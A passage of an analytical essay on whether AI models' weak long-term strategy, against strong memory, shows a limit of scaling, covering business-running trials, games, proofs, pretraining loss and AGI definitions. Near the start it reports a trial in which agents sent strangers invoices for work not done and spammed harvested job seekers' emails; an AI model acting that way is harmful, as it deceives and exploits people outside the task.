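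Most people would probably also have failed to invent a business and make a profit within 77 hours, though someone experienced in online advertising might have earned a little. The short deadline makes this a poor test of long-term strategy, because spending that would pay off in a month counts only as a loss. The test is better evidence that the agents can set up a working business and find a few customers, which Fable did in four of its five attempts.

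An earlier trial produced no sales. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) gave seven agents $300 and a computer each and told them to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. Qwen 3.8 sent strangers $12,431 in invoices for work it had not done, while Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and sent them spam. Muse slept for more than 40 hours straight. This trial had no human comparison either. The invoices and spam are more serious than a failure to make money. Because Andon banned contact with strangers, we can't know whether the newer models would have behaved better without the ban.

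### Which failures recur and which have faded

The models repeatedly skipped a small effort up front that would have given them useful information later. This was a query about a rival in Civilization, a practice game with an unfamiliar deck in Earthborne Rangers, and a few years of research on an unproven product in the battery simulation. Astra may have done the same in December. It calculated that doing nothing would be most profitable, but 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) reports Andon's view that this conclusion rested more on pessimism than on data. With so little advertising, Astra had few chances to find out whether anyone would buy. Its caution did limit its losses, so it is harder to call this a mistake than the unchecked victory screens in Civilization.

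Poor records are another common problem. Generality Labs, which audited the Earthborne Rangers test in July, found that agents filled their notes with anecdotes instead of long-term strategy and left contradictions in them. Epoch chose not to make the agents tidy their notes because it considers doing so unprompted part of the skill. It has since seen more capable models take better notes and learn more from practice. The café's repeated orders and the unfinished plans in Civilization could have a similar cause, but neither study tested whether better notes would help.

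The weaknesses that have faded most clearly are the inability to improve with practice and the general weakness at unfamiliar games. In 2024, *GameBench* found that neither GPT-3.5 nor GPT-4 matched people across nine games, and that GPT-4 at its worst did worse than random moves. Astra's result in Earthborne Rangers is strong evidence that a language model can reach human level in a long strategy game. It is weaker evidence about play against opponents who adapt, since the game has none. The published CivBench and Back Bay Battery results do not include the GPT-6 models, so they don't show whether Astra would have noticed France in time or kept paying for the new battery.

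## Does the uneven profile show a limit of scaling?

Some critics of the AI industry doubt that bigger models and more training will lead to general intelligence on their own. The contrast between near-perfect copying and weak strategy seems to support them, through an argument with four premises:

1. Language models far exceed people at memory.
2. They fall behind people at strategy.
3. Scaling, which means adding parameters, data or computation, improved their memory but not their strategy.
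4. The cause lies in the design of the models or in the way developers train them.

If all four are true, and general intelligence requires strategy, then scaling alone will not produce it.

The premises come from different people. Patel and colleagues defend a version of the fourth by attributing Stroop test errors to self-attention, which they say has no separate mechanism for enforcing a goal. The cognitive psychologist Gary Marcus, perhaps the best-known critic of scaling, defends the conclusion by pointing to a different weakness. Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025) reports his view that language models lack world models (internal representations of how things work) and will probably never deliver the revolution their developers promised. According to Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson*, he thinks general intelligence also requires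 better reasoning about time and space and the ability to derive structured representations from raw data. He expects these problems to take at least a decade to solve.

### How much of the memory came from scaling?

The first premise is true of test scores, although the list was still in the models' input when they answered. But scaling explains less of this success than the third premise assumes. Exact repetition, the most impressive result, is due more to self-attention than to size. Models with only 7 to 9 billion parameters repeated 50 digits almost perfectly in de Langis and colleagues' tests, and the copying circuit can form in a network with two layers. Larger models did tend to have larger spans on harder memory tests.

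The argument therefore compares memory, which the transformer design makes easy, with strategic reasoning, which a model has to learn. Memory unsurprisingly came first, and that order is weak evidence about whether strategic reasoning will follow.

### Proofs and programs as evidence of planning

The second premise was a fair summary of most tests until early 2026. It now needs qualifying because the best models' scores on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 rose from below 1% to 100% between March and November, in the setup that kept their reasoning.

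Mathematics provides evidence from outside games. Proving an open conjecture resembles solving a sliding puzzle. Known results are the starting state, valid deductions are the legal moves, and the theorem is the goal. But nobody knows in advance whether a proof exists, and an approach can fail after many pages. The prover has to choose which intermediate results to prove before knowing whether they will help.

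GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture by July 2026. In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*, reports that the proof unnerved many people in the industry. A system that could not plan probably could not contribute much to results like these.

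Large software projects make similar demands. An agent that rewrites a big program in another programming language has to choose an order of work, keep thousands of parts consistent and notice when a change in one place breaks something elsewhere. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan writes that AI now produces nearly all the code at many companies, but that these companies still need engineers and release software only moderately faster than before. The amount of code AI writes is therefore a poor measure of how well it plans, because people may still be deciding what to build and in what order.

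Proofs and rewrites also leave out much of what makes strategy hard, such as mistakes that can't be undone and people who respond to each decision. A company that spends its research budget on the wrong product may not get another chance, whereas a mathematician who abandons a failed approach loses only time.

### The reply that computers can check these tasks

A more common objection is that a computer can check a formal proof, or run a new program alongside the old one to see whether they behave the same way. Checking helps during reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful answers, because a program can grade millions of attempts without human help. It also helps when people use the model. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

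1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a system has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each independent attempt, it has a 95% chance of producing at least one correct proof in 300 attempts, and a proof checker can pick it out. An investor with 300 business plans, three of them good, has no such checker to identify the good ones.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on easily verified tasks and on open-ended ones. They had leading agents carry out open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. This is a good test of strategic reasoning because researchers must choose questions and experiments whose value depends on what comes later.

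Kapoor and colleagues do not conclude that scaling has reached a limit. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and plan to repeat the test with newer models. In a separate note, Narayanan says that the weaknesses they found in creativity and judgement could disappear soon.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) gives some support to the idea of a chasm. Progress had sped up on three of four measures since reasoning models appeared, and all three concentrate on mathematics and programming. The fourth measure, which uses the WeirdML benchmark, showed no speed-up. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools. A computer can check these answers too, so ease of checking can't be the whole explanation. Epoch suggests that developers may not have trained models for such restricted conditions, but it also had only about a year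 of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which makes a change hard to detect.

There is also a large gap between benchmarks and everyday work. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a person. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares this kind of trend with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. His reconstruction of the trend for 1 September gives 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate, which is 133 times the figure from OpenAI's data (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the figure from Google's (about 9 minutes). When he compares the same models, the benchmark estimates are still 33 and 41 times longer.

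Some of this gap could have other causes. Critics suggested to Naam that some of the workplace tasks were impossible and that Anthropic, for which he had little data, might be far ahead. Even so, a gap this large is a good reason not to treat benchmark results as a measure of how well models handle messy work.

Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won't stop AI progress*, replies that people confuse models being worse at a task with models improving slowly at it. GPT-5.4 completed none of the realistic legal tasks in Harvey LAB in March 2026, while GPT-6.2 completed about 16% in November. In another test, models and experts rate more than a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. If the trend since 2023 continues, models will match the experts on this test in the first half of 2028.

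These are real gains, though GPT-6.2 still failed about five in six of the legal tasks. Todd's evidence also has a built-in bias, because his charts can include only tasks that someone has found a way to score. The hardest tasks may be those where people disagree about what success means, or learn only years later whether they succeeded.

Easy checking also doesn't fully explain the results on ARC-AGI-3. Models may have trained on similar games with automatic scoring, but every move counted against them during the test. GPT-6 Astra still beat the human baseline on almost every level, so it cannot have succeeded just by trying everything until something worked.

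A narrower version of the second premise therefore holds. Models still seem to do worse when feedback is slow or ambiguous, as in open-ended research and running a business. This weakness is serious, but it has little to do with the contrast between memory and strategy that the argument began with.

### Three places to add computation

Whether scaling improved strategy depends partly on what counts as scaling. Developers can use more computation for pretraining, for reinforcement learning, or for letting the model reason longer before it replies. Critics of "scaling alone" often mean pretraining, but much of the progress since 2024 has come from the other two.

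The usual measure of pretraining is loss, also called log-perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns some probability to "chocolate". Researchers take the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct token, average the results over the whole text and reverse the sign:

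loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69. Lower is better.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which argues that most other methods harness intelligence that comes from pretraining (Pachocki, 2026). According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. At these losses, the typical probability (geometric mean) that a model gives the correct token is 37%, 40% and 47%. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, or a probability of about 50%.

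The decline in pretraining loss was far from steady. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart. He concludes that, except for the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training after pretraining and the shift to reasoning models.

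This weakens the third premise, because many of the poor results on card sorting, planning and strategy come from models released between 2023 and 2025. If OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved in that period, the failures of its models are poor evidence of what better pretraining would achieve, though they don't show that it would have helped either.

### What produced the gains of 2026?

Pretraining loss measures only one of the three kinds of scaling. Anthropic's chief science officer notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that this loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. According to OpenAI, written reasoning does not lower it either. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the difference came from reinforcement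 learning.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to separate the effect of lower pretraining loss from other sources of improvement in 19 reasoning models with public parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. He used a formula that predicts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, from its pretraining loss and release date. With loss held constant, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year. The best models of this kind improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of that pace (52%, with a range of 35% to 75%) seems to come from something other than lower loss. Ivanov isn't sure the same holds for the closed models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

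Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, raised the concern that the speed-up in OpenAI's pretraining might be partly an artefact of measurement. One reason for this concern is that OpenAI measured loss on computer code, and recent models are trained on more code. Ivanov got similar results with code, web text and a mixture of other material, so the choice of text may not matter much.

If the speed-up is real, it could also be temporary. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied the research accumulated in that time all at once. That would produce a sudden drop in loss without a lasting change in the rate of progress.

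In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024 onwards), nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's capability scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each change might reflect the start of large-scale reinforcement learning at that company. If so, Anthropic's speed-up does not show that AI was accelerating its own development, although some people had read it that way.

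OpenAI's loss broke from its earlier trend in 2026, but two general capability indexes did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that this gap arises because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Whatever the reason, better prediction did not translate directly into higher scores, so pretraining probably does not account for all the gains of 2026.

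The ARC-AGI-3 results separate some of the causes of better strategic performance. Retained reasoning and compaction raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score without any scaling, and longer reasoning helped Astra mainly when the harness discarded its private reasoning. Astra's large lead over Sol with the same simple harness must come mostly from the model. OpenAI's pretraining and reinforcement learning could both have contributed, but the scores do not show how much each did.

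Scaling in the broad sense very probably improved strategic reasoning, and the third premise is false. Pretraining alone might well have been insufficient, but no leading developer now relies on it alone.

Reinforcement learning could run into a different kind of limit. *METR Time Horizons*, a forecast from early 2026, predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending on computation. If it accounts for 1% of that spending, a developer can increase it tenfold and raise the total by only 9%. If it accounts for half, a tenfold increase makes the total five and a half times as large. This kind of limit would slow progress in general, not strategic reasoning in particular.

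### Do abilities rise together?

If scaling improved memory more than strategic reasoning, larger models should have more uneven profiles than smaller ones. The best early evidence suggests that abilities tend to improve together. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023, revised 2024) compared the scores of 591 models on 12 tests of reasoning, specialised knowledge, reading and mathematics. Models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others, and a single general factor explained much of the pattern. Larger models scored higher on this factor, but each increase in size brought a smaller improvement.

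The study is of limited use for the argument about memory. It did not include a test of memory span, because developers had no standard one for language models. Its reasoning tests also had little to do with strategy. In one, the model chose the most plausible next sentence in a short story, such as one about a woman trying to bathe a dog. Many of the 591 models were adaptations of others, so the number of independent models is probably much lower, even though Ilić and Gignac removed near-duplicates. They also leave open whether the general factor reflects intelligence or mainly expertise acquired in training.

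Hou and colleagues' newer study addresses the question more directly because it includes both memory and control. Its larger models also tended to do better on many tasks, even though digit span and n-back scores were almost unrelated. Models can therefore tend to improve with size and still have an odd profile, in which skills that go together in people are largely unrelated.

Neither study tested long games or open-ended research, so they cannot show that strategic reasoning improves along with other abilities. They do make it less likely that scaling improves only one narrow skill. If two abilities improve at the same rate but one starts two years behind, tests at any given time will show a gap, even though neither ability has reached a limit.

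### Two readings of Astra's notes

The fourth premise, that the models' design or training causes the failures, is wrong in some cases. In the hangman experiments, for example, the main cause was a harness that discarded the model's reasoning.

Other failures do seem to come from training. Xu and colleagues blamed the training signal for shallow planning in models that could not write out their steps, and teaching the models to write them out largely removed the limit. A weakness caused by the training method may therefore not last, because developers can change the method.

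Marcus has argued for years that AI needs symbolic world models, which represent objects, properties and rules explicitly, as an equation or a computer program does. On this view, a neural network that only learns statistical patterns would keep making mistakes that a system with such a model would avoid.

Both sides have used the compact symbolic notes that ARC Prize found in Astra's ARC-AGI-3 runs as evidence. Marcus, quoted by the forum user gleem in *On Progress Toward AGI*, called it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product explicitly builds and manipulates symbolic world models during some of its most impressive work. He also accepted that Astra looked like a genuine advance.

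The notation can also support the opposing reading, because nobody gave it to Astra. ARC Prize describes it as shorthand that the model made up while playing, and the Standard harness only carried the notes forward. If a language model learned to write and use symbolic descriptions through training, its developers did not have to build a separate symbolic component, which is roughly what supporters of scaling would predict.

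Astra's success is good evidence that explicit descriptions of objects and rules help with unfamiliar problems, as Marcus has long said. It is also evidence against the stronger claim that scaled language models can't produce such descriptions themselves, and only that stronger claim supports a limit of scaling. However, the notes don't show how OpenAI trained Astra. If OpenAI rewarded it specifically for writing symbolic notes, or changed its design to make this easier, critics could fairly say that more than scaling was involved.

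Marcus has a better case with systems to which people did add a symbolic part. According to Antithesis, he points to the coding tool Claude Code as an example of AI companies quietly adopting symbolic methods while maintaining that scaling will be enough. Some of the highest scores on planning tests also depend on conventional search programs. These hybrids show that the companies no longer rely on scaling alone, but they don't show that a pure language model would have failed.

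*Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, an older post on the Astral Codex Ten blog, questions Marcus's standard by arguing that people don't have perfect world models either. They have complicated, messy patterns of thought that approximate one when they work well. If that is right, a model's absurd mistakes show that its approximation is poor in places, and more training might improve it.

Astra's notes are only modest evidence against Marcus's wider view. Deriving rules from coloured grids is an example of turning raw data into structured representations, one of the abilities he expected to take at least a decade. But the games are deterministic, so success on them does not show that Astra could describe a market or a political dispute, where causes are uncertain and people's intentions are hidden.

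### Does general intelligence require an even profile?

Even a permanent weakness at strategy would rule out general intelligence only if general intelligence requires strategy. Definitions differ on this point.

Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define artificial general intelligence as matching or exceeding the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divide human cognition into ten abilities, including reasoning, working memory and long-term storage of new memories, each worth 10% of the total score. GPT-5 scored 57% overall. It received 0 of 10 points for long-term storage and 4 of 10 for working memory, which in their tests also covers images and sound.

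Under this scheme, extreme strength in one area cannot make up for weakness in another. A model that repeats a million digits gets no more credit than one that performs at the level of a capable adult. Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that very long context windows can hide a missing ability, because a developer can put old information that the model has not learned back into the prompt. The definition therefore requires a fairly even profile, at least up to the human level, but a total score can still hide a serious gap. A system with full marks on nine abilities and zero on the tenth would score 90%.

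ARC Prize's definition requires a system to be able to learn any skill a person can, just as efficiently. A system could meet it with a very uneven set of skills today, provided it could learn the ones it lacked, much as a good pianist may never have learned to swim. Digit span matters here only if it helps the system learn. But a single human skill that the system could not learn as efficiently as a person would disqualify it.

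The two definitions also treat lasting memory differently. Suppose a model masters a game within one conversation but has to start from nothing the next day. Hendrycks and colleagues would deduct points because it can't store the experience. Under ARC Prize's definition, whether this counts against the model depends on whether a skill is considered acquired if it lasts only as long as the context window or survives only in a file of notes. ARC-AGI-3 does not settle this, because it measures how efficiently a player learns each game, not whether the player still knows it a week later.

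Ilić and Gignac use a third meaning, from psychology, in which general intelligence is the tendency of different abilities to rise and fall together. It exists at every level of performance. The models in their study might already have it, although they were far weaker than people at many things. Ilić and Gignac chose the more cautious term "artificial general ability" because the models might have acquired expertise without intelligence.

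People's abilities are not very even either. Ilić and Gignac report that the general factor explains 40% to 50% of the variation in human test scores, which leaves at least half to more specific abilities and to error. A person can have an excellent vocabulary and a poor sense of direction. Language models are unusual in how large the differences are and in which abilities are strong or weak. People can repeat only about seven digits, so it would be strange to require a machine that copies text to match human performance on every test rather than exceed it on some. Melanie Mitchell calls AI a form of "alien intelligence" that works through non-human mechanisms, and argues in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) that researchers lack adequate methods for measuring it.

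The weaknesses could matter in practice even if everyone agreed on a definition. Narayanan predicts that AI will take over any work that people understand well enough to specify as a task, while people keep the hard-to-formalise work between tasks. That work would often include deciding which problem to work on or when to abandon a plan. If he is right, a model could far exceed people at most individual tasks and still depend on them to choose the next one.
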